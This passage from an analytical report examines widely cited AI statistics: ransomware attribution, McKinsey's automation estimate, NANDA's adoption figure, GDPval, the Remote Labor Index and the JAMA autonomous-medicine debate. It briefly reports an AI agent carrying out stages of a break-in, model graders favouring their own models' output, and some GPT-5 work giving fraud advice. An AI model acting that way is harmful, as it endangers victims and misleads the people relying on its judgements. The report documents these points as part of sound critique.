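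Beaumont called the paper "CyberSlop", meaning baseless claims about AI threats that trusted institutions publish for somebody's profit. As grounds, he reported that Siegel, the lead author, and other MIT academics sat on Safe Security's advisory board, and that the paper didn't disclose it. Techzine reports that two MIT professors had board roles and that the company was funding the collaboration. The paper lists two of its authors as Safe Security employees but has no statement about funding or board positions.

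The company's interest shows most clearly in the paper's recommendations. Siegel and colleagues advise companies to use AI to measure their cyber risk, which is part of Safe Security's business, and support this advice by citing a promotional article on Safe Security's website. A higher figure for AI attacks makes the advice sound more urgent. This doesn't prove that anybody deliberately inflated the number. Careless researchers who expected to find AI everywhere could have made the same mistakes, but a sponsor with a product to sell had little reason to look for errors.

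MIT Sloan took the paper down and posted a note that it was being updated after recent reviews. Siegel told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware was increasing, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare now. The second point is hard to reconcile with the paper itself, which had reported a measurement to two decimal places.

A revised version doesn't seem to have appeared. MIT Sloan retitled its promotional article, Church's *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense*, which now has an editor's note saying that references to the paper were removed while the researchers update it. The article still makes the paper's three recommendations, but without the evidence that was supposed to justify them. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* reports that one TechRadar writer covered both the original claim and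 its withdrawal. The second article didn't mention the first, and the first had no correction.

The critics were right about the paper, but their claims also went further than their evidence. Beaumont argued that AI-generated ransomware "is not a thing", because investigators keep finding the usual ways in, such as stolen passwords and unpatched equipment. That is good evidence that AI hadn't changed how criminals break in, but weaker evidence about whether they used a chatbot to write a script or translate a ransom demand, which would leave few traces on a victim's network. The same limit applies to Hutchins's testimony and to the lack of any mention of AI in CISA's advisories. In 2024, AI probably did most of the work in only a small share of attacks, but the share that involved any use of AI was unknown.

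### McKinsey's 57% of work hours

The consultancy McKinsey published a more careful statistic in November 2025. In *Agents, Robots, and Us*, Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues (2025) estimated that demonstrated technologies could in theory automate activities that take up about 57% of US work hours. Software, which they call "agents", accounts for 44 percentage points and machines that do physical work for 13. They say plainly that the figure measures technical potential and does not forecast job losses.

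The estimate comes from a method that McKinsey has used in some form since 2017. Analysts use government descriptions of about 800 occupations to divide the work into about 2,000 activities, such as answering customers' questions or stacking shelves. They rate the level each activity needs of 18 human capabilities, including understanding language, recognising emotions and fine movement. They then rate the level that existing technology has reached on each capability. An activity counts as automatable when technology has reached the required level on every capability it needs.

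The share is Σ hₐIₐ / Σ hₐ, where hₐ is the hours people spend on activity a, and Iₐ is 1 if technology meets every requirement of that activity and 0 otherwise. Answering a routine billing question might need only language and information retrieval, so its hours would count. Calming an angry customer might also need a high level of emotional skill, and if technology fell just short of that level, none of those hours would count.

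Because each activity is rated all or nothing, one changed rating can determine whether a large part of the economy counts as automatable. For example, McKinsey analysts estimated in 2017 that technology could automate about half of all working time. *The Economic Potential of Generative AI* (Chui, Hazan and colleagues, 2023) raised the estimate to between 60 and 70%, and attributed the increase largely to AI's better understanding of natural language, which is needed for activities that take up a quarter of all working time.

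The 2025 figure is lower than the 2023 one, although AI improved a great deal in between. The two aren't strictly comparable, because the earlier estimate covered many countries and the later one only the United States. Because AI didn't get worse, the drop must come from differences in coverage, data or ratings, so a single figure like 57% is more uncertain than it looks.

Outsiders can recompute the ransomware figure but not the 57%, because McKinsey hasn't published its full ratings of what each activity needs and what technology can do. Only the government's lists of occupations and tasks and its employment estimates are public. Another analyst could build a similar model and get a different answer without either making an arithmetic mistake. The method also includes no test in which workers and machines do the same activity. In OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals in office work,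 whatever its faults, graders did look at finished work.

McKinsey's "in theory" estimate also ignores cost. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu tried to account for it. He estimated that about 20% of US work tasks were exposed to AI and that companies could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks, about a twelfth of McKinsey's figure. He counted a narrower set of technologies and required them to pay for themselves, so both estimates could be reasonable answers to different questions. His is probably too low by now, because AI has become cheaper and more capable since 2024.

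McKinsey has a commercial interest in the gap between what companies could automate and what they have automated, because it advises them on closing it. Yee and colleagues put the potential gain for the US economy at about $2.9 trillion a year by 2030, provided that organisations prepare their workers and redesign how work is done. McKinsey sells help with both, so a large estimate with these conditions attached gives companies a reason to hire a consultant. This doesn't make the 57% figure wrong, and the researchers state their caveats more prominently than most vendors do. But a company that used the figure to plan its staffing would be treating an upper estimate of what machines might do as a forecast of what they will do.

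### MIT NANDA's 95% of companies

The most popular statistic among AI sceptics also came from people with something to promote. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) opens by reporting that 95% of organisations were getting "zero return" from generative AI, despite investing $30 to $40 billion in it. The report came from NANDA, a project at the MIT Media Lab that develops infrastructure for AI agents to find and work with one another. After Fortune covered it in August 2025 under a headline about failing pilots, many commentators cited it as evidence of an AI bubble.

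The researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences. The conference respondents were a convenience sample, like the graduate students and online workers in many AI benchmarks. The researchers acknowledge that their figures are only "directionally accurate", come from interviews rather than company accounts, and may reflect different definitions of success at different organisations.

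The report doesn't give enough detail to show which responses produced the 5% success rate. If it came from the 52 interviews, it represents about three organisations. Even with a random sample, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate of about 2 to 16%.

The definition of success matters even more than the sample. The 5% refers to AI tools built or bought for a specific task, such as processing insurance claims. A tool counted as a success only if users or executives said it had a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit. About 60% of organisations had evaluated such tools, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The other 95% therefore included the 40% that had never evaluated one, and another 40% that had evaluated one without starting a pilot.

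Among organisations that had run a pilot, 5 out of 20, or 25%, succeeded. That is low, but a one-in-four success rate is common for new business software, and the report doesn't compare these pilots with pilots of other technologies. Fortune's version of the claim, that 95% of pilots were failing, therefore doesn't match the report's own figures. The report encouraged this error by stating in its summary that 5% of pilots were extracting millions in value, which treats pilots and organisations as the same thing.

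Another part of the report is hard to reconcile with either rate. It says that about two-thirds of projects with outside partners reached deployment, compared with about one-third of those that companies built themselves. Any mixture of the two gives a rate above 25%. The researchers may have used a looser definition of deployment there, or a different group of projects, but they don't explain the difference.

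General-purpose chatbots did better. Nearly 40% of organisations had deployed tools such as ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot, and employees at more than 90% of the companies surveyed regularly used personal AI tools for work. The researchers left chatbot use out of the headline figure because it mainly helps individuals and rarely shows up in company accounts. That is defensible in a study of profit, but "zero return" is a poor description of the result, because a company benefits when an employee finishes a report an hour early, even if nobody records it.

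Other surveys from the same year give far higher success rates. In McKinsey's *The State of AI* (2025), 39% of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit, though most of them attributed less than 5% of that profit to AI. *Accountable Acceleration* (2025), a survey of about 800 business leaders by the Wharton School and a consultancy, found that roughly three-quarters saw positive returns. Executives who approved a purchase have a reason to say it worked, so these surveys probably err in the opposite direction. The McKinsey result seems the most informative of the three because it distinguishes any effect from a large one. It suggests that in 2025 most companies had no measurable gain in overall profit and a substantial minority had a small one.

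The NANDA researchers had no obvious reason to disparage AI in general, but a finding that almost every existing product fails is useful to a group promoting the next kind. They argued that pilots fail because most tools don't remember earlier work or learn from feedback. They recommended agents that do, and named the infrastructure that would connect those agents, including NANDA itself. Sceptics who wanted evidence that AI doesn't work could use the same number.

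### One definition for criminals and companies

The results depend heavily on the definitions. The ransomware paper counted an attack if the gang behind it had any supposed connection with AI. If NANDA had applied that rule to companies, more than 90% would have counted as "AI-enabled", because their employees used chatbots. If the ransomware researchers had required a marked and sustained effect, as NANDA did, they would have had no evidence that most of their 2,272 attacks qualified. McKinsey's rule is looser than either in one respect, since an hour of work counts even if nobody has ever automated it.

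The ransomware data cover 2024, so showing that the 80% figure was unfounded for that year is weak evidence about 2026. Anthropic's account of the spying campaign is vague about percentages, but it documents a case of hackers directing an AI agent through most stages of a break-in by late 2025. Somebody who remembers only that experts laughed at the MIT paper could wrongly conclude that criminals still make little use of AI.

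NANDA's interviews ended in the first half of 2025, so they mostly concerned tools that companies had chosen a year or more before the latest models came out. The 95% figure therefore isn't evidence of how projects that started in 2026 are doing. McKinsey's 57% is also out of date, but the direction of the error is easier to predict. Its method compares activities with what technology can already do, so better models should raise the estimate unless the analysts also change their ratings or their list of activities.

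Measuring how much ransomware now involves AI would take a different kind of study. Companies that investigate break-ins could draw a random sample of cases and record whether the evidence in each shows that criminals used AI, shows that they didn't, or is inconclusive. They would also need to distinguish AI that helped write an email from AI that chose and carried out the next step of the attack. Repeating the count each year under the same rules would show a trend, even if many cases remained inconclusive.

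## OpenAI's comparison of AI with professionals in office work

In September 2025 OpenAI published GDPval, which is based on finished work, unlike McKinsey's 57% figure. Professionals compare documents, spreadsheets, slides and other work by AI models with experienced people's work on the same tasks. OpenAI reported that the best model matched or beat the expert in 47.6% of comparisons, and that models did the work about 100 times faster and cheaper than people. The quality figure is fairly reliable for the kind of work tested, but most of the savings disappear once somebody has to check the results.

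### How OpenAI chose the work and graded it

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) chose the occupations in *GDPval* from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector, they picked the occupations with the highest total wages among those done mostly on a computer. An occupation met this condition if an OpenAI model classified at least 60% of its official tasks, weighted by importance and frequency, as digital. This produced 44 occupations, including lawyers, nurses and industrial engineers, whose workers earn a total of about $3 trillion a year.

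GDPval leaves out work that depends on personal data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Its nursing tasks are therefore mainly writing tasks.

OpenAI recruited professionals with at least four years' experience and an average of 14, and accepted fewer than one applicant in ten. Each wrote tasks like those they get at work, usually with files attached, and supplied the finished work. Reviewers checked every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, but the published scores come from only 220 of them, five per occupation.

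This is a strong human baseline. The professionals were well qualified and used their usual tools, and each answered a request they had written themselves. Another professional, given only the written request, might sometimes have misread it, as a model might, so if anything the arrangement favours the humans.

OpenAI gave other experts in the same occupation the request, the files and two or more unlabelled pieces of work to rank. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, giving 1,980 comparisons per model. A model's score is its *win-or-tie rate*, the share of comparisons in which graders rated its work as good as or better than the human's.

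The grading wasn't perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally mentioned its own name. Graders who recognised a model could have marked it up or down, so the direction of any bias is unknown.

The scoring rule also counts ties in the AI's favor, so a score of 50% looks like parity even when the AI won fewer comparisons than the humans. If graders call 10% of comparisons a tie and split the rest evenly, the AI and the humans each have a win-or-tie rate of 55%. Patwardhan and colleagues count a tie as half a point when they measure how often graders agree with each other. Using the same rule for the models would have lowered every score by half that model's share of ties.

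### A competitor in first place

OpenAI tested four of its own models and one each from Anthropic, Google and xAI. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 came first, matching or beating the experts in 47.6% of tasks. In the sentence after that figure, OpenAI describes models as matching or beating the experts in "just over half the tasks", which is wrong for Claude and every model below it. OpenAI's best model, GPT-5, had a win rate of 39.0% in the paper's cost analysis, and the older GPT-4o had 12.5%.

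OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a rival's win and for running Claude through Anthropic's own app, where the model could use a new feature for creating files. A company trying to make a competitor look bad could have tested a more basic setup and reported the results accurately. Still, the broader finding that AI is close to expert quality helps sell every laboratory's models, including OpenAI's.

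Claude's lead came largely from the look of its work, such as page formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. A longer prompt telling GPT-5 to inspect its files removed all the stray black squares, which had appeared in more than half of its PDFs. That prompt and some changes to the set-up raised its win rate by about five percentage points. OpenAI left the improved configuration out of its main ranking, whereas the headline result of the earlier bar exam study came from its best prompt.

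These models are now several generations old, and current ones would score higher. But OpenAI has not published a GDPval score for its newer flagship. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* calls that model state-of-the-art at professional work and promotes its results on other tests. An October 2026 report by EconoTimes notes the missing result, which it says leaves open whether the model meets the economic standard in OpenAI's definition of artificial general intelligence. OpenAI may have dropped the test because expert grading is slow and expensive, or because a newer benchmark was better advertising. Either way, a series of scores that a company publishes about its own models, and can stop at any time, is weaker evidence of a trend than one that an outsider maintains.

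### The saving after somebody checks the work

The 100-fold figure compares the time and fees for running a model with the time and pay of a professional. For GPT-5, Patwardhan and colleagues calculate ratios of 90 for time and 474 for cost. They call these ratios "naive", because they ignore differences in quality and the work of putting the output to use. Their appendix gives a more realistic version, in which a professional runs the model once, checks the result, and does the task unaided if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

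M + R + (1 − w) × H

where M is the model's running time, R is the time needed to check its work, w is its win rate, and H is the time the professional needs without AI. Across the 220 tasks, H averaged 404 minutes and R averaged 109. GPT-5's running time was about 4.5 minutes, or 404/90, so the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or 360 minutes. The professional saves 44 minutes on a job of nearly seven hours, which makes the work 1.12 times as fast. The same sum in dollars gives $307 instead of $361, a saving of 15%.

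The table applies the formula to the four OpenAI models. The last row is a hypothetical model that runs as fast as GPT-5 and never fails.

| Model | Win rate | Speed-up with no checking | Minutes per task with checking and redoing | Speed-up with checking and redoing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 327× | 464 | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 186× | 398 | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2% | 161× | 373 | 1.08× |
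| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 90× | 360 | 1.12× |
| Flawless model | 100% | 90× | 113 | 3.6× |

GPT-4o has the largest naive speed-up, but it is the only model that makes the professional slower. At these averages, trying a model saves time only if it wins more than about 28% of the time. Even the flawless model makes the work only 3.6 times as fast, because the professional still spends 109 minutes checking the output. Better models cannot bring the speed-up near 100-fold unless people check much faster or stop checking.

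Several assumptions make the AI look worse than it would in practice. The 109 minutes is how long graders took to judge unfamiliar work, with at least one other version to read, and a professional who used the model every day would get faster. The formula also assumes that the model's inadequate work is discarded, although a person could often repair it. Someone usually checks human work too, but the calculation leaves out that checking.

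The human time is also uncertain. Professionals estimated it themselves, and the paper gives two different averages for the same 220 tasks, 404 minutes in the cost analysis and about 9.5 hours in a summary of the tasks. With the longer time, GPT-5's speed-up rises to 1.24, still far below 90.

### How bad the failures were

The calculation counts any work that lost to the expert's as a failure. Patwardhan and colleagues had other experts rate how serious the failures were in a sample of GPT-5's losing pieces. Roughly 48% were acceptable but weaker than the human's work, 26% were bad, and 3% were catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong, such as an incorrect diagnosis or advice to commit fraud. In the remaining 23%, the new expert thought GPT-5's work was better than the human's.

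A professional content with acceptable work would redo only the bad and catastrophic pieces, about 18% of the total. The expected time would then fall to about 185 minutes, making the work 2.2 times as fast with GPT-5. That may be the right calculation for an internal memo, which doesn't need to be better than an expert's.

Catastrophic errors could cancel the saving from using GPT-5 where mistakes are expensive. They occurred in 3% of the 61% of GPT-5's work that lost to the experts', or about one piece in 55. At $54 saved per task, 55 tasks save about $3,000. If the person checking the work missed every catastrophic error, an average loss of $3,000 per error would cancel that saving. If the person caught nine in ten, the break-even loss would be $30,000, still small next to the cost of a serious medical or legal mistake. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their cost analysis leaves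 such mistakes out. But they didn't rate the experts' losing work for severity, so nobody knows whether the experts made catastrophic errors less often than GPT-5.

### Complete instructions and a single attempt

Graders rated 89% of the tasks as well specified, meaning the request was about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. Patwardhan and colleagues concede that in real life people often have to work out what the task is and find the information themselves. They tested this with requests that were on average 42% as long as the originals and left out details such as where to find certain data in the files. GPT-5 did worse on these because it struggled to work out the context.

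GDPval also allows only one attempt, with no conversation, which can disadvantage both professionals and models. In ordinary work, a professional can ask a client what a vague phrase means, and a user can tell a model to fix the black squares in its PDF, which takes a few seconds.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI progress, has tested models on work where they must find the context themselves. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a test on some of the organisation's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the grading criteria on average, which doesn't mean that they finished two-thirds of the tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met the standard Epoch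 expects of an employee. Epoch is one small and unusual employer, and it has a stake in whether AI could replace its own staff. Even so, the results suggest that having to find the context still handicaps models much stronger than those in GDPval.

SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells research on the chip and AI industries, disagrees with OpenAI's choice of occupations. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) call it a mistake to build a general benchmark from shares of GDP or an official list of occupations. They expect AI revenue to concentrate in a few fields, so their test covers eleven, including chip design and quantitative trading, and omits government, real estate and insurance. This selection suits investors, SemiAnalysis's natural customers. The best model scores 12% on the test. OpenAI's selection suits anyone who wants to know about office work in general, though its 220 graded tasks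 involve only 14% of the occupational tasks counted in OpenAI's paper.

### The Remote Labor Index

A month after GDPval, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reported an almost opposite headline result from another test of paid work. It used complete projects collected from freelancers, and the best AI agent finished 2.5% of them to a standard that a paying client would accept. Most of the researchers were from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies AI developers with training data.

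Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests AI on 240 projects, chosen from 550 that the team gathered from 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. Each project includes the client's brief, the input files, and the professional's finished work with its price and the hours it took. The mean project took 28.9 hours and cost $632.60. The projects include 3D models, architectural plans, animation, audio and data analysis, but none requires talking to the client. Three evaluators decide by majority vote whether the AI's work satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

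According to the page, all scores are based on 230 private projects, and the other ten projects are public. But the scores are multiples of 1/240, so the public projects appear to count too. They can add at most about four points, but this matters for the low early scores because developers could have trained on the public projects.

By July 2026 the best score had risen to 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The latest figure comes from Anthropic's comparison at the launch of Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) reports that the model scored 41.3% and GPT-6 Astra 20.8%.

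| Date | Leading agent | Score | Projects out of 240 | Who published the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 | Scale AI and Center for AI Safety |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 | Scale AI and Center for AI Safety |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic |

The 2.5% figure is badly out of date as evidence that AI can't do freelance work. Hinchcliffe, an analyst who advises corporate technology chiefs, rightly adds that the 41.3% isn't a share of the world's jobs.

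Some of the rise came from changes to the agents' set-up. In 2025 each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. By July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours, better software, and a second AI that criticised drafts until it approved them or the money ran out. The Center for AI Safety defends these changes as a way to avoid understating what the models can do. That is reasonable, but it means the trend reflects changes in both the models and their set-ups.

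If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 budget on every project, its fees would have come to about $950 for each project that evaluators accepted, more than the freelancers' average price. It probably spent less, since the organisers set the budget so that most projects would finish below it. The index's measure of cost savings counts a failed project as a saving of zero, but in practice the client would lose the fees and the time spent discovering the failure. OpenAI's 100-fold figure also omits these losses.

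### GPT-5's two scores

The results of the two tests differ far more than their choice of models can explain. GPT-5 was evaluated on both, and it won 39.0% of comparisons on GDPval but completed four of the 240 freelance projects (1.7%).

The main reason is probably the kind of work. GDPval consists mostly of documents, spreadsheets and slides, which models produce by writing text or code. Many freelance projects need professional design software and trained visual judgment, and evaluators often described the AI's work on them as childlike or amateurish. Scale Labs found that the agents' few successes were concentrated in a handful of areas, including report writing and data retrieval, which are the closest to office work.

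The grading standards differ too. On GDPval, flawed AI work wins if the grader thinks the human's version is worse. On the Remote Labor Index, the AI's work has to satisfy the brief as well as the professional's and be fit for a client. Evaluators use the professional's work as the reference, so they know which piece is the AI's, and this could make them harsher on it. A project also fails if one essential file is missing or corrupt, and more than a third of the early failures involved incomplete work.

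The length of the freelance projects seems a less likely explanation. On GDPval, models did worse on tasks that took people longer. On the freelance projects, the Center for AI Safety found that the models' success stayed level or rose slightly as human working time increased. The models could not do some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished some long ones in minutes.

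Scale AI had a commercial reason to welcome the 2025 result, which might persuade developers to buy more training data. Meta bought almost half of the company in 2025, and no Meta model appears in the July ranking. Scale also runs the human grading, so it grades the work of possible customers. The Center for AI Safety campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI, and a steep rise in scores supports its case better than a low score does. These interests conflict, and AI has since made large gains on the test, so the test doesn't look designed to keep AI's scores down. Publishing the individual verdicts would let outsiders check the grading.

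### When an AI model is the judge

Human grading is so expensive that both teams tried replacing it. Patwardhan and colleagues built a grader on GPT-5, and it agreed with human experts 65.7% of the time, while two human experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. Two graders choosing at random would agree about half the time, so the AI grader achieved only about three-quarters of the above-chance agreement that people did. It was less reliable when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, and the researchers connect this with evidence that models favour their own output. They offer the grader to the public, but don't consider it a full substitute for experts.

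The Center for AI Safety's experiment shows how an AI judge that looks accurate can fail on newer models. The judge opened both pieces of work and decided whether a client would accept the AI's. The team adjusted the judge's strictness until it accepted about 3% of the work by four earlier models, as the human evaluators had. They then used it on two models that weren't part of that adjustment.

| Model | Human evaluators | AI judge |
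|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The AI judge still ranked models in roughly the right order, so it could show which of two was better, but its measure of how much work AI can do was wrong by a factor of two to three. One brief asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a realistic image of the result. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture from an image generator, but its actual 3D model was crude and had no surface detail. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice, which takes the same skill with professional software that the AI workers lacked. Earlier models may have failed in more obvious ways that an AI judge could see.

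Human judges also need checking. Nearly a quarter of GPT-5's losses on GDPval changed to wins when another expert judged them. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement among its evaluators, but almost every project was failing when it published that figure. Two evaluators who each passed 3% of projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. If they each passed 41% at random, they would agree only about half the time, so a new agreement figure for Fable 5.2's projects would be a much better test of the evaluators.

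## Comparisons that understate AI

The Remote Labor Index's figure of 2.5% was accurate in October 2025, but within a year it badly understated what AI could do. Low estimates can mislead as much as high ones, and some people have reasons to prefer them. In 2026, investors in AI and the doctors' association argued over whether AI needs doctors to supervise it.

### The case for AI without doctors

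In August 2026 *JAMA*, the American Medical Association's journal, published an opinion piece by the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel, the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, Khosla's son Neal, and Emanuel's research assistant, Abe Baker-Butler. In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* they write that generative AI already "rivals or outperforms" licensed physicians at five cognitive tasks:

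- drawing out the relevant facts from a patient
- listing the possible diagnoses
- choosing diagnostic tests
- prescribing treatment that follows guidelines
- managing chronic diseases

They also claim, more boldly, that AI alone is likely to do these tasks better than doctors who use AI. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, quotes their forecast that such systems will be ready for "some, maybe many, workflows by 2030".

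Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) cites 159 simulated consultations in which physicians rated Google's AMIE favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint 97% of the time, against 50% for doctors. It also cites a trial in which diabetes patients who adjusted their insulin with a voice-based AI reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, while those in standard care took more than 56. The article repeats Microsoft's original figure of a fourfold lead over doctors, which the company reduced two months later.

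OpenAI's o3 put the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 internists did so in 15.9% of the 302 they reviewed. The different case sets can't explain that gap, because even if o3 had solved all 75 cases the internists didn't see, it would still have solved about half of the other 302.

Emanuel and his co-authors base their claim about doctors who use AI on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments. It found that adding AI improved people's results where people did better than AI, but adding a person made results worse than AI alone where AI did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. One proposed reason is that experts tend to override an algorithm even after learning that it is more accurate than they are.

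### What each side stood to gain

The Medical Republic's *JAMA editors hallucinating, not AI* sets out the authors' interests. Emanuel is a venture partner at Oak HC/FT, which invests in healthcare companies. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, which uses AI to provide primary care. Vinod Khosla has invested in Curai and was one of OpenAI's earliest backers. In Khosla Ventures' *Medicine Needs to Get Serious About AI*, he disclosed the stake in Curai, his son's start-up, and described a service in which doctors supervise AI assistants. Such a company would presumably save money if regulators let it drop the supervision.

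*JAMA* printed the authors' biographies, but its press release called their opinion column a "peer-reviewed study", and *Forbes* then reported it as new research. The oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that the conflicts are not unusual, because most essays in *JAMA* come from people who profit from what they recommend. The Medical Republic cites an audit that found such conflicts in nearly 22% of the journal's 2016 editorials on drugs and devices by US physicians. That is far below the majority Prasad claims, but high enough to make his comparison fair.

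The main critic was John Whyte, chief executive of the American Medical Association (AMA), whose members would lose work if regulators let AI practise alone. The AMA had already published *Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don't call it doctor*, which distinguishes AI as a tool from the practice of medicine. After the article appeared, the AMA released a framework stating that doctors remain central to care.

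### Whyte's three objections

*American Medical Association Fires Back* (Landymore, 2026) reports Whyte's complaint that some of the studies were simulations. The complaint is largely right, and Emanuel and his co-authors list the same weakness among their caveats. According to a table comparing physicians with AI on clinical reasoning in *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), most of the studies rely on simulated patients and written case summaries.

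Some of the evidence does come from real patients, as in the insulin trial, though adjusting a dose is a narrow task and the AI may have done better simply because it was available every day. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises the *Science* study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on tasks that included real emergency department cases. The model worked only from text, and Narang (2026) cautions that clinical practice also involves what a doctor sees and hears.

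Whyte also cited a *Nature* study from February in which, he said, most patients struggled to get expert help from chatbots. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) actually appeared in *Nature Medicine*. Its participants were 1,298 members of the British public, who read invented scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups used chatbots running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ respectively. A fourth used whatever they normally would, mostly internet searches.

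Given the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These users did worse than people without chatbots at naming conditions, and no better at choosing what to do.

Robert Wachter, a physician who had criticised Emanuel and Baker-Butler's article, published their reply on his own site in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited* (Wachter, 2026). They argued that the participants were go-betweens. Someone who reads that a patient has the worst headache of their life may type "bad headache", but someone who has that headache wouldn't. This is a reasonable point, but it also counts against the AMIE study they prefer, which used actors who were presenting somebody else's illness too, though probably with more rehearsal.

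Poor descriptions from the go-betweens could explain why the chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, down from 94.9% with the full scenario. The larger drop, to under 34.5%, came when people left a relevant condition out of their final answer after the chatbot had mentioned it. They had to pick it out from other suggestions, and only about a third of all the suggestions were correct. An AI system that made the decision itself would avoid that step.

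A bigger gap for Whyte's purpose is that Bean and colleagues didn't have doctors interview the participants, so the results can't show that a doctor would have learned more from them. The paper's introduction also cites two experiments in which doctors with AI help did worse than AI alone, which supports Emanuel.

The best evidence for Emanuel's position is a study of 461 real visits, described in the reply. The AI questioned patients in an online chat and recommended treatment. Doctors with access to the AI's recommendations then saw the patients and made worse recommendations. This answers the objection that AI outperforms doctors only when given a tidy summary. The study is weaker evidence that supervision does harm, because the doctors may not have read the AI's recommendations.

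None of this shows that patients recover better. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* describes a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics where AI support improved the records of diagnoses and treatment plans but didn't reduce treatment failures. The AI was advising clinicians, so Emanuel could reply that the clinicians were the problem. Supporting that claim would require a trial of AI alone that measured patients' health, and the article cites very little evidence of that kind.

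Whyte's third objection, quoted by The Medical Republic, was that "medicine is not a collection of tasks". Emanuel and his co-authors had limited their claim to cognitive tasks and accepted that surgery and childbirth still need people. But their title asks about "the best medical care", which includes much more than the five tasks. Wachter agrees with them that AI will often beat doctors when it has a curated set of facts, and expects it to learn to assemble those facts itself. He disagrees with them about how much patients will keep valuing the rest of doctors' work. The title Emanuel used in September, *Autonomous AI will beat AI-assisted physicians at some medical tasks by 2030* (Emanuel, 2026), fits the evidence much better.

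### Old models in new papers

Bean and colleagues conclude that "current generations of LLMs" don't seem to help people understand medical information. GPT-4o, the best-known model they tested, was 21 months old when the paper came out. They at least name their models in the abstract. Many researchers test an old or cheap model and report the result as a fact about "AI". This can mislead readers even if nobody profits from it.

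Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how common this is. They searched OpenAlex, a database of academic work, and found 112,303 papers from January 2022 to April 2026 that mentioned language models. An AI model read the titles and abstracts and kept the 18,574 that tested a named model on an applied task and gave a numerical result. The main measurement covers the 12,668 papers for which they had the necessary data.

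They scored each model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number and sets GPT-5 at 150. A paper's gap is

gap = (score of the best model available to the public on the test date) − (score of the best model in the paper)

About one paper in six tested the best model available, which counts as a gap of zero. The median gap was 10.45 points, more than the 7.9 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released nine months apart. The median ranged from 3.09 points in scientific reasoning to 12.63 in education, and the gap grew by about four points a year.

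The size of the gap depends heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, but only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could process gave that date. For the rest, they assumed the tests were run 180 days before publication, then tried other assumptions.

| Time assumed between test and publication | Median gap |
|---|---|
| None | 14.84 |
| 180 days | 10.45 |
| 365 days | 3.83 |
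| Only papers that state the date (746) | 3.52 |

The papers with stated dates suggest that the typical gap at the time of testing was closer to 4 points than 10, although researchers who record the date may also choose models more carefully. The first row matters more to readers because it roughly measures how far the tested model trailed the best one at publication. Much of that gap probably built up between testing and publication. Gringras and Salahshoor warn against treating the differences between rows as the effect of peer review, since they didn't follow individual papers through review.

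Readers often can't tell what the researchers tested. Many papers say only "ChatGPT", a name that has covered a long series of models. Gringras and Salahshoor treated it as GPT-3.5, which made some papers look more outdated than they were. When they instead matched the name to the model in use at the time, the median gap fell to 9.01. Other details were scarcer:

| What the paper states | Share of relevant papers |
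|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model (full text) | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on (full text) | 21.2% |
| Whether reasoning was on (abstract) | 2.2% |
| Whether the model had tools (full text) | 5.6% |
| Every setting that applied (full text) | 1.2% |
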